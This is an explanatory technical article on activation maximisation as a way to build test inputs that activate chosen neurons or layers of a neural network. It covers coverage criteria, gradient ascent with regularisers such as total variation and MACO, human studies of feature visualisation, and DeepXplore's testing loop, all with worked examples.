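# Activation maximisation for generating test inputs that reach chosen neurons or layers

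## What does it mean for an input to reach a neuron or a layer?

Activation maximisation is a technique for finding an input that makes a chosen part of a trained neural network respond as strongly as possible. A search procedure changes the input in small steps until the response stops growing, while the network stays unchanged. Machine-learning researchers devised the technique to find out what individual elements of a network detect. Software testers later adopted it to build inputs that activate parts of a network that ordinary data leave inactive.

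### Units, layers and thresholds

A neural network is a large function built from many small ones, called units or neurons. Each unit takes in several numbers and outputs one, its activation. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw input (for a grey image, one number per pixel), the output layer holds the result, and the layers in between are hidden layers. A hidden unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. This sum is the pre-activation. The unit then applies a non-linear function to it, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the larger of zero and the pre-activation. A ReLU unit therefore outputs zero when its pre-activation is negative. The weights and biases are set by training.

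Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work through on paper. Their network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and has two hidden layers of three ReLU units each, with every bias at zero. The weights into the three units of the first hidden layer are (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1). On the input (0, 1) the pre-activations there are 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. Carrying the sums on to the second hidden layer, and doing the same for a second input, gives these values:

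| Unit | Activation on (0, 1) | Activation on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, unit A | 1 | 4 |
| First hidden layer, unit B | 0 | 0 |
| First hidden layer, unit C | 1 | 0 |
| Second hidden layer, unit D | 3 | 8 |
| Second hidden layer, unit E | 0 | 12 |
| Second hidden layer, unit F | 8 | 0 |

An input reaches a unit when it pushes the unit's activation above a stated threshold. With the threshold at zero, the input (0, 1) reaches four of the six hidden units. The input (1, 0) reaches unit E as well, so a test set containing both inputs reaches five. A test set's neuron coverage is the share of units reached by at least one of its inputs, here five sixths, or 83%.

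Unit B's pre-activation is −2 times the second input. Because the second input is never negative, no permitted input can raise unit B above zero, so more tests or a better search will not help.

The tester chooses the threshold, which affects how many units count as reached. With a threshold of 5 instead of 0, the same two inputs reach only three of the six units. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives zero as an example value and notes that inputs that activate a unit become harder to find as the threshold rises. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a work on describing what neurons detect, sets a separate threshold for each neuron, at the top 1% of its activations. A unit can easily count as reached under one convention and unreached under another, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold.

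Reaching a layer is harder to define, because a layer outputs a list of numbers and a threshold applies to a single number. For one input, a simple approach is to reduce the list to one number, for instance the average activation, and set the threshold on that. For whole test sets there are many measures. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a general definition of coverage, which can apply to a single neuron, a group of neurons within a layer or a group that spans several layers. Some test-set measures use no threshold. Neural Coverage, a measure from 2023, scores a layer by how widely its units' activations vary, separately and together, across the test set.

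That avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the score can fall as tests are added. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give the example of a unit whose activations on two tests are +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding two more tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. A count of units above a threshold cannot fall this way, because a unit that one test has reached stays reached whatever tests are added. The count also has a maximum of 100%, which Neural Coverage lacks.

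### Changing the input instead of the weights

The search relies on the gradient of an activation with respect to the input, which is a list with one entry for each number in the input. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation changes as that number changes. In the small network, unit A computes 4 times the first input plus the second, so its gradient is (4, 1). Raising the first input by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the activation, while raising the second by the same amount adds 0.1. Both entries are positive, so a search that follows the gradient increases both inputs until it reaches (1, 1), where unit A outputs its maximum of 5. For units deeper in a network, the chain rule gives the gradient by working back layer by layer from the unit to the input.

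Training uses nearly the same calculation with the roles exchanged. It holds each example fixed and changes the weights so as to reduce an error; activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and changes the example. Unit A shows the difference. On the input (0, 1), its gradient with respect to the input is its pair of weights, (4, 1), while its gradient with respect to the weights is the input, (0, 1). In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights and biases, $x$ for the input and $h(\theta, x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit, the search looks for

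$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} h(\theta, x) \quad \text{with } \theta \text{ fixed.}$$

Some limit on $x$ has to go with this, or the search could simply make the input larger and larger.

With ReLU, unit C has a pre-activation of −1 and an activation of 0 on the input (1, 0). Small changes to the input leave the activation at 0, so its gradient is zero and gives the search no direction to move in. The gradient of the pre-activation is still (−1, 1), which does give a direction. It therefore matters which of the two quantities the search maximises, and papers do not always specify this.

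### From pictures of features to tests

The name "activation maximisation" comes from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009). One way to learn what a unit detects is to find the images in a dataset on which it responds most, but Erhan and colleagues noted that it is unclear how many images to keep or what those images have in common. They also realised that they could search beyond the dataset, so they started from random pixels and followed the gradient to maximise the unit's response, which a footnote defines as its pre-activation. Their networks had been trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting points, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because such a function may have many local maxima.

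In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) compare the idea to earlier neuroscience experiments in which Hubel and Wiesel showed visual stimuli to a cat and found a neuron that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations.

Most people who have seen the technique's results saw them in 2015, as DeepDream's psychedelic pictures. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and adjusted it towards an image that a classifier would label a banana or a dumbbell. They could also choose a whole layer and amplify whatever it detected in a photograph. Early layers produced strokes and ornament, while later layers produced animals and buildings. They released the code two weeks later, on 1 July.

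The dumbbell images are the ones that matter for testing, because optimising an input exposed a flaw in what the network had learned. Every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached, and the three engineers guessed that the training images had never included a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. A person still had to look at the picture and notice the arm.

Software testers began using the same gradient in 2017, when Pei and colleagues used it in DeepXplore to push inactive units above a threshold. They also introduced neuron coverage to track how many units had passed the threshold. According to Kim and colleagues, it was the first coverage measure designed for neural networks. Many variants have followed, and Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have tried most of them on image networks and only recently on language models.

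### What a test needs

A test case consists of an input and a way to judge the response, which testers call the oracle. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is trivial, since an input of 7 should return 49. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, observe that decades of progress in generating inputs automatically have done nothing to solve the problem of checking the outputs. The problem is worse for neural networks, because people train them when they cannot write down the right answer for every input. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) notes that there are therefore no defined expected values to compare with. Activation maximisation supplies only the input, so the tester still needs an oracle, however high the activation.

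A tester's reason for wanting that half comes from code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests executes. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program with a bug that appears only when the input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef. If inputs are 32 bits long, a random one has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the bug. A coverage tool would immediately show that some lines had never run, and the tester could then construct an input that runs them.

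Code coverage is useless for testing a neural network, because the program runs the same series of multiplications and additions for every input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code while activating less than 10% of the units. The active units differ from one input to the next, so Pei and colleagues counted active units instead.

Inactive units matter because a unit with an activation of zero contributes zero to every unit it feeds, whatever the weights on those connections. In the small network, the weights leading out of unit B are −7, 6 and 4, but every test would give the same result with any other numbers in their place. Testing can't reveal a mistake in such weights until some input activates the unit, much as it can't reveal a mistake in a line of code until the line runs. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier that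 sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one unit that detects noses and another that detects red. If the two together tip the result towards "car", the mistake will go unnoticed until the classifier is given a picture that activates both, such as a clown with a red nose.

The analogy with code coverage has two limits. The first also applies to ordinary software. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), drawing on long experience of testing at large software companies, stress that coverage shows only that a test has executed a line, not that the line is correct. They find coverage most useful for identifying code that no test has run. The second limit is specific to networks. A line of code either runs or does not, whereas an activation can take any value, and a unit that misbehaves at 12 may be harmless at 0.1. Experiments are needed to determine whether covering units leads testers to faults,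 as covering code sometimes does.

### Policies and the states they meet

Everything so far assumes a network that takes one input and returns one answer. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, produces networks that act repeatedly. *Part 1* of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial defines a state as a complete description of the agent's world at one moment, and an action as a move the agent can make. The reward is a number that scores each step, and the return is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

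Some of these networks have one output unit per action. Each unit's activation is a Q-value, the return the network predicts if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. A tester can try to maximise a Q-value like any other activation, or try to maximise the activation of a hidden unit instead.

For a policy, "reach" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An input reaches a unit when it pushes the unit's activation over the threshold. A state is reachable when some trajectory leads to it from a permitted starting state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The rules of the environment fix which states can follow from the current state and the agent's action, so a policy receives only the states these rules lead to, whereas an image classifier might receive almost any photograph.

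An input can activate a unit strongly even if the network would never encounter it in use. For an agent that plays a tennis video game from pixels, an optimiser might produce a screen with two balls that strongly activates a hidden unit, although no series of moves can put a second ball into play. The agent might also play for hours, through thousands of reachable states, without activating that unit. Activation maximisation has done poorly on game-playing agents, and an input that no game can produce is weak evidence about how an agent plays.

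Three questions apply to any input that activation maximisation is meant to produce. Can any input the network accepts reach the unit? Could the input occur, either as a picture from a real camera or as a state that some trajectory reaches? Does the test reveal a fault, meaning a response that a trustworthy oracle would reject?

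## How is an input optimised to activate a chosen neuron or layer?

The search starts from some input, often random noise, and repeats one step many times. In each step it runs the network on the current input, works back through the layers to find the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to the input, and moves the input a short way along that gradient. With $x_t$ for the input after $t$ steps and $h(\theta, x)$ again for the activation of the chosen unit, the update is

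$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial h(\theta, x_t)}{\partial x_t}\right).$$

The tester chooses the step size $\eta$, a small positive number. The clip function moves any entry outside its permitted range to the nearest limit. For example, if pixel brightness must lie between 0 and 1, a value of 1.3 becomes 1. Zhu and Cangelosi give the same rule without the clipping, under its usual name, gradient ascent. They run it for 1,000 steps on every image.

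### Four units worked by hand

Take a new network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1, and four ReLU units. Units A and B form the first layer, C and D the second:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5),$$

$$C = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 0.6), \qquad D = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1.2).$$

Suppose a tester wants to activate B and starts from (0.3, 0.3). B's pre-activation there is −0.9, so B is inactive and, like the inactive ReLU unit in the earlier network, has a zero gradient. The search therefore has to follow the pre-activation, whose gradient is (1, 1) everywhere. With a step size of 0.25, each step adds 0.25 to both inputs:

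| Step | Input | Pre-activation of B | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.3) | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.55) | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third step would take both inputs to 1.05, so clipping returns them to 1. No permitted input gives B a value above 0.5, so the search has found the true maximum in this example.

C is harder to activate, even if the search uses its pre-activation from the start. At (0.9, 0.95), A is inactive and B is 0.35, so C's pre-activation is −0.25. Small changes to the inputs affect only B, and raising either input raises B, so the search moves to (1, 1) and stops there because both inputs are at their upper limits. C's pre-activation is now 0 + 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so C is still inactive. A search starting from (0.9, 0.2) does activate C. A is 0.7 there, B is inactive and the gradient is (1, −1), so a single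 step leads to (1, 0), where A is 1 and C is 0.4.

The point (1, 1) is a local maximum because no small move away from it increases C's pre-activation, although a distant point gives a higher value. Lowering $x_2$ from there raises A by exactly as much as it lowers B, so the pre-activation stays at −0.1 until $x_2$ drops below 0.5. B then stays at zero while A keeps rising, so the pre-activation increases. Gradient ascent uses only the slope at the current point, and the slope at (1, 1) does not reflect this later increase.

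Switching to the pre-activation doesn't prevent every zero gradient either. At (0.2, 0.6), A and B are both inactive, so C's pre-activation is −0.6 and no small change to the input alters it. Maximising the pre-activation bypasses the target's own ReLU, but the gradient still has to pass back through the ReLUs of A and B. A deep network may have dozens of ReLU layers between the target and the input.

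The usual remedy is to restart from a different point. For C, 7/16 of the starting points in the square (about 44%) lead to (1, 0) and activate the unit. Another 7/16 have a zero gradient, so the search never moves, and the remaining eighth end with C's pre-activation stuck at −0.1. Five random starts therefore have a 94% chance of including one that activates C. Unit D stays inactive however many restarts the tester tries, and showing that no input can activate it requires a proof.

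Restarts can also produce different inputs for the same unit. Most of the nine runs by Erhan and colleagues ended at roughly the same pattern, but their networks were small. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, ran the search six times on a photograph classifier with the same settings and initial noise, and got six similar but distinct images for each class. Carloni considers this variability useful because each run can show a different aspect of what the unit responds to. It also helps testers, who generally want more than one input per unit.

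### What to maximise

A single unit is the simplest target. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists other common targets, including the channel. Most image networks contain convolutional layers, which apply each small set of weights at every position in the image. The units that share a set of weights, one per position, make up a channel. To activate a channel, the search maximises the sum or average of its units' activations, which favours repeating the same pattern all over the image. Zhu and Cangelosi do much the same in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, by combining one entry from every patch's list of activations.

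If the target is a class, such as "ladybird", the search can maximise either the class's output unit or the probability that the network calculates from it. The network turns the output units' values, called logits, into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If two classes have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Lowering the second logit to −5 raises that probability to 99.9% without changing the first logit. A search on the probability can succeed by suppressing the other classes, which is why Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the logit.

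For a whole layer, the objective that produced the DeepDream pictures is the sum of the squared activations. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the gradient of $a$, so each unit's gradient is weighted by how active the unit already is, and an inactive unit contributes nothing. In the small network, both first-layer units are active at (0.9, 0.7), with A at 0.2 and B at 0.1. Ascent on $A^2 + B^2$ favours A from the first step and ends at (1, 0), where A is 1 and B is 0. This raises the layer's score from 0.05 to 1 but leaves only one of the two units active. The objective amplifies whatever a layer has already detected, which was DeepDream's purpose. For activating a layer's inactive units, it is better to target them one at a time, or at least to leave out the square.

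The last kind of target is a direction in activation space. A direction is a list $v$ with one number for each unit in a layer, and the objective is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by its number in the list. For example, Unit C computes this sum for the first layer with the direction (1, 1), then subtracts 0.6. Directions are useful because a network may represent something through a combination of units rather than a single unit.

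One way to find such a direction is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the layer's activations on photographs of, for example, horses from its activations on other photographs. The probe's weights are then the "horse" direction, but this label may be misleading. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained standard probes for 148 concepts, which were right 81% of the time on average. They then trained a second set of probes using only photographs that the first set had wrongly accepted, so that no example contained the concept, and these probes were still right 74% of the time. Much of what a "horse" direction detects may therefore be fields and fences, and an image optimised along it can be full of both.

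A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds directions without labels. It is trained to re-express a layer's activations using features, only a few of which are active at once. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, started from noise and maximised one such feature of an image classifier. Circular shapes appeared first, and the final image showed objects with the texture of golf balls.

### Why an unconstrained search produces noise

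With two inputs, the search needs no constraint other than clipping. Applied to an image, the same procedure usually returns something close to television static that still activates the unit very strongly.

The number of pixels is a large part of the reason. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each entry in the gradient has a size of 0.01. If the search shifts every number by 0.01 in the direction its entry indicates, the activation rises by about 15, though the change is barely visible. Adding a recognisable object would require coordinated changes to thousands of pixels to raise the activation as much. The entries for neighbouring pixels need not have the same sign, so one pixel may get lighter while the next gets darker. Such rapid alternation is called "high frequency", whereas photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, with brightness changing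 gradually over large areas.

Trained networks make this noise worse. Zhu and Cangelosi note that the gradient often has large high-frequency components and that networks are sensitive to small high-frequency changes. The same sensitivity underlies adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost imperceptibly to make a classifier err. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) adds that the noise appears less often in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which suggests that it comes from the network as well as from the search.

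Carloni describes the difficulty as "too many solutions". A vast number of images strongly activate any given unit, but hardly any look like photographs. The remedies all exclude some of the images that don't.

### What each remedy forbids

Many remedies replace the objective with $h(\theta, x) - \lambda R(x)$, where the regulariser $R$ is large for inputs that the tester considers unnatural and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the image that maximises this objective is the most probable one under a distribution proportional to $\exp(h - \lambda R)$. So the regulariser is an assumption about which images are likely, and the result reflects that assumption as well as the unit.

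**Size penalties.** The simplest regulariser penalises the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme values. It does little to reduce noise, because shuffling the pixels of a smooth image into static leaves the penalty unchanged. It can also stop the search before the neuron activates. If a tester maximises B's pre-activation in the small network minus $\lambda(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, the search settles where both inputs equal $1/(2\lambda)$, if that is at most 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, both inputs end at about 0.83 and B is active. With $\lambda$ at 1, they end at 0.5 and B's pre-activation is −0.5. A tester who saw only the second run might conclude that no input activates B. Any regulariser carries this risk, so a failed search is worth repeating with a smaller $\lambda$.

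**Total variation** is a penalty that adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so it depends on how they are arranged. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6, while the same values arranged as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 have a total variation of 1.8. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, add 0.1 times the gradient of the activation at each step and subtract 0.1 times the gradient of the total variation. On a classifier of small colour images, this brought out the wings of an aeroplane, the antlers of a deer and the ears of a cat. They also describe a shortcut, blurring the image slightly at every step instead of using the penalty. Both versions discourage abrupt changes in brightness, including the edges of real objects. Fel and colleagues object that such penalties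 suppress genuine detail along with the noise.

**Random shifts and crops.** Here the program shifts, rotates, rescales or crops the image at random before each step, so that the search maximises the average activation over all these versions:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[h(\theta, \tau(x))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a randomly chosen transformation. This rules out patterns that work only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. Static usually loses its effect when it moves by a few pixels, while a wing is still a wing. Deeper networks need more and stronger transformations. According to Fel and colleagues, Olah and colleagues used at least a dozen to get good images from VGG, a network design from 2014, and no number of them is enough for more recent designs.

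*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) uses random noise in a similar way. At each of 2,048 steps, the program adds noise to every pixel, with a variance that falls steadily from 1 to 0. Large shapes withstand noise best, so they stabilise first, and finer detail can develop only as the noise fades.

**Fixing the Fourier magnitudes.** The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Zhu and Cangelosi update these waves instead of the pixels and also use random transformations. Any image is still possible, but the search takes a different path, which changes the local maximum it finds. When Fel and colleagues used an earlier version of this approach to make images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, the images still had far more high-frequency content than photographs.

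Their own method, MACO, makes this impossible. It sets every wave's magnitude to the average for a large set of photographs, $r$, and lets the search change only the phases, $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[h(\theta, \tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The reason for leaving the phases free is that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO also needs just two random transformations, a crop and some added noise. As a check, Fel and colleagues showed the images to other classifiers. For images optimised on a network called ResNetV2, VGG16 recognised the intended class 90% of the time with MACO and 20% with the earlier Fourier method. High agreement suggests that an image contains something characteristic of the class and does not merely exploit a quirk of one network.

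Optimised images that look more natural activate the unit less. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and noise from MACO, the average logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, and the images became less similar to photographs.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses MACO to maximise the summed activations of the six units that contribute most to a classifier's decision, then checks whether the resulting image still contains what led to that decision. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the classifier assigned the image to the original class 92% of the time. For a vision transformer, it did so only 11% of the time when the transformer's own units were maximised, but 99% when features from a sparse autoencoder were maximised instead. The regulariser was the same in both cases, so a poor image may be due to the choice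 of target.

**Generative models.** The strictest remedy is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. If $G$ turns a latent vector $z$ into an image, the search becomes

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; h(\theta, G(z)).$$

The gradient passes back through the tested network and then through the generator. The weights of both stay fixed, and the update changes only $z$. The search can therefore return only images that the generator can produce. Fel and colleagues accept that the results are realistic even for large networks, but they object that nobody can separate the tested network's contribution from the generator's. A generator trained only on faces would return a face even for a unit that detects wheels. A failed search may therefore reflect a gap in the generator. Researchers have also tried this approach with generators that produce video game states.

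Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from noise and gradually removing it. At each stage, their method estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation for that estimate and nudges the image to increase the activation. It aims to draw a random sample rather than find a maximum, sampling from the distribution of natural images reweighted so that each additional unit of activation multiplies an image's probability by a fixed factor. They compared the method with MACO on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, adjusting both methods to reach similar activations. Four people who did not know which method had produced which images rated how clearly each set conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The diffusion method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. The panel was small, but two AI models that rated the images also preferred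 the diffusion method. Zhou and colleagues warn that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to. A tester may be looking for those patterns.

All these remedies assume that the input can change by small amounts. Words cannot, so language models need a different kind of search.

### How well the images describe a unit

An optimised image often seems to explain what a unit detects, such as golf balls. Several groups have tested whether seeing these images helps people understand the unit.

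Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images for a channel and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The references were either images optimised with the method of Olah and colleagues or photographs from a dataset. People chose correctly 82% of the time with the optimised images and 92% with the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Part of the gap may be because people were also tested on photographs.

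*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that optimised images had no clear advantage over alternatives, such as photographs, in helping people understand what activates a unit. One argument for optimised images is that they should contain only the cause of the activation, whereas photographs mix causes with coincidences. A dog's eyes usually come with a dog's face, so photographs may not reveal which of the two activates the unit. In the experiment, 323 online participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, each with a different square patch covered, and had to say which copy still activated the unit more. They were right 68% of the time with optimised images, 66% to 67% with the alternatives and 60% with no reference images.

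Both experiments used the method of Olah and colleagues. Fel and colleagues ran a similar covering task with 174 people and found that MACO images did improve predictions, while images from the older method helped no more than having no images. The units they tested all came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class, so the result may not hold for hidden units.

If an optimised "cat" image shows how a network processes cats, it should activate much the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* by comparing activations layer by layer in Inception-V1, an image classifier. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds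 of the layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third.

They also showed that the images can be faked. They built a small circuit into a classifier that distinguishes photographs from images undergoing optimisation and sends the two along different paths. Optimising an input for a unit that responded to feathers in photographs then produced images of a doughnut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The circuit proves that a unit's optimised image can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, though nobody suspects ordinary networks of containing one.

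Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose someone knows a function's maximum and minimum values and where they occur, and wants to predict its value for some other input. For neural networks in general, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint of the two values. The small network shows why. Unit C has its maximum of 0.4 at (1, 0) and its minimum of 0, and so does a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(5(x_1 - x_2) - 4.6)$. On the input (0.9, 0.1), C outputs 0.2 and the other unit outputs 0, a difference that cannot be found by studying the maximum.

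Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images are suitable for exploring but not for confirming. In Carloni's results, for example, optimised images for "hammer" and "nail" contained fingers and hands, and those for "llama" contained wire fences, much as optimised images for "dumbbell" contained arms in 2015. These are good leads about what a classifier may have learned by mistake, but confirming one requires testing the classifier on an image without the extra feature, such as a llama without a fence.

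### Why a poor description can still be a good test

Saying that a unit responds to golf balls and little else is a claim about every input. A tester only needs to know whether one particular image reaches the unit, and can find out for certain by running the network once and reading the activation, whatever the image looks like. If the network responds wrongly to that image, the response is still wrong even if the image is not typical of what activates the unit. The theorem about maxima is therefore not an objection to testing.

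A tester doesn't need the maximum either. In the search for B, the input crossed the threshold of zero at (0.8, 0.8), one step before the end. Geirhos and colleagues observe that optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. Stopping at the threshold can avoid some of that excess, and it leaves the input closer to where it started, which helps if it started from a real photograph.

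A more serious problem for testers is that an optimised image may activate the target through a combination of earlier units that no photograph produces. A failure on such an image is real, but it may never occur in use, and a correct response is weak evidence of how the network handles photographs that activate the same target.

The tester also has to know the correct response to the input. An image of static can activate a unit, but it has no correct label, so an oracle can't judge the network's response. The best reason for a tester to use regularisers and generative models is that they make it more likely that someone can say what the image shows.

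Optimised images are hardest to interpret outside everyday photography. Carloni trained a network to tell male from female patients in chest X-rays. Retraining the whole network, instead of just its last layer, raised its accuracy from 80% to 96%, but the optimised images became more abstract and harder to interpret. They came from the units for "male" and "female", and even a radiologist probably couldn't have told which was which. Miao and Matveev had more success with lung ultrasound scans. In their images for COVID-19, they could make out B-lines, the bright vertical streaks that doctors look for, though they were judging by eye and already knew which signs to expect.

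## How does an activating input become a test case?

The search described so far produces an input that activates one chosen unit. To build a test set from many such searches, a program must track which units its tests have already reached so that it can target the others. It also needs an oracle for every input it keeps.

### Counting the units that tests have reached

Let $N$ be the set of units in a network, $T$ the test set, $t$ the threshold and $h_n(x)$ the activation of unit $n$ on input $x$. Neuron coverage is

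$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : h_n(x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\,\}\right|}{|N|}.$$

For the four-unit network, take a test set of two inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a threshold of zero:

| Unit | Activation on (1, 0) | Activation on (1, 1) | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | No |

Coverage is three out of four, or 75%. No test set can cover more, because covering D requires A and B to add up to more than 1.2, and their sum never exceeds 1.

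The formula in Pei and colleagues' 2017 paper counts a unit only if it is above the threshold on every input, which would give 0% here. This looks like a slip, since they say elsewhere that one input is enough. *RobOT* (2021), a paper on robustness testing, also counts a unit if at least one input puts it above the threshold.

What counts as a neuron varies too. Pei and colleagues list 14,888 neurons for VGG-16, yet its first convolutional layer alone has 64 channels of 224 by 224 positions, or more than 3 million units. The network's convolutional and pooling layers have 5,696 channels, and its fully connected layers, in which every unit receives the whole previous layer, have 9,192 units. These add up to 14,888, so a "neuron" in these results is often a whole channel.

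One experiment also rescaled activations in networks whose layers had different ranges. For each input, the lowest activation in a layer became 0 and the highest 1, and a neuron counted as reached if its rescaled activation passed a threshold of 0.75. The most active neuron in a layer therefore counted as reached, however weak its response. Ten random inputs still reached no more than 34% of the neurons in any of the 15 networks, and under 2% in the three trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

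### Finer criteria, and which ones target a layer

Neuron coverage ignores how far above the threshold an activation goes. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, therefore recorded the lowest and highest activation of each unit over the training data and defined coverage relative to that range. They added two criteria for layers. The last column gives their results for LeNet-4, a small classifier of handwritten digits, on the 10,000 test images of the MNIST dataset:

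| Criterion | What a test has to do | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Put a unit's activation in a new section of its training range, divided into k equal sections | Unit | 39.7% (k = 10,000) |
| Boundary coverage | Push a unit below its training minimum or above its maximum | Unit | 9.1% |
| Strong activation coverage | Push a unit above its training maximum | Unit | 13.5% |
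| Top-k coverage | Make a unit one of the k most active in its layer | Layer | 62.2% (k = 1) |
| Top-k patterns | Produce a new combination of the most active units in all layers | Layer | 787 patterns (k = 1) |

Strong activation coverage suits activation maximisation best, because the search stays the same and only the threshold changes. Boundary coverage also requires activations below the training minimum, which a ReLU unit cannot produce if that minimum is already zero, so a network of such units could never exceed 50% boundary coverage. The 39.7% in the first row is less worrying than it looks, because 10,000 images could fill 10,000 sections only if each landed in a different one.

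Top-k criteria compare a unit's activation with those of the other units in its layer. Raising the unit's activation may not be enough, because the same change to the input may raise other activations even more. A search could instead maximise the difference between the unit's activation and the highest activation among the other units. A unit can also be in the top k while inactive. On input (1, 1), C and D tie at zero, so a top-1 count would have to include an inactive unit.

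Guo, Tao and colleagues reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) and classed 27% of the internal coverage criteria for feedforward networks as layer-level. One of these criteria counts the on-off combinations of units in a layer. In the four-unit network, (1, 0) and (1, 1) each activate a different unit in the first layer, which covers two of the layer's four combinations. The other two require an input such as (0.9, 0.7), which activates both units, and one such as (0.3, 0.3), which activates neither.

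### DeepXplore's loop

Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to test several networks trained for the same task, using their disagreements as the oracle. The program works as follows:

1. Take a seed, which is an unlabelled input that all the networks assign to the same class, $c$.
2. Choose one of the networks at random, $j$, and try to change its answer.
3. Choose a unit, $n$, that no test has reached, and compute the gradient of a joint objective with respect to the input.
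4. Adjust the gradient to satisfy constraints on the input, then take a step.
5. If network $j$ now disagrees with the others, keep the input, update the list of units reached and go to the next seed. Otherwise, return to step 3.

The program stops when coverage reaches a level set by the tester. The joint objective is

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2\, h_n(x),$$

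where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. Maximising the first two terms lowers that probability in network $j$ while keeping it high in the others. The last term is ordinary activation maximisation, and $\lambda_2$ sets its weight.

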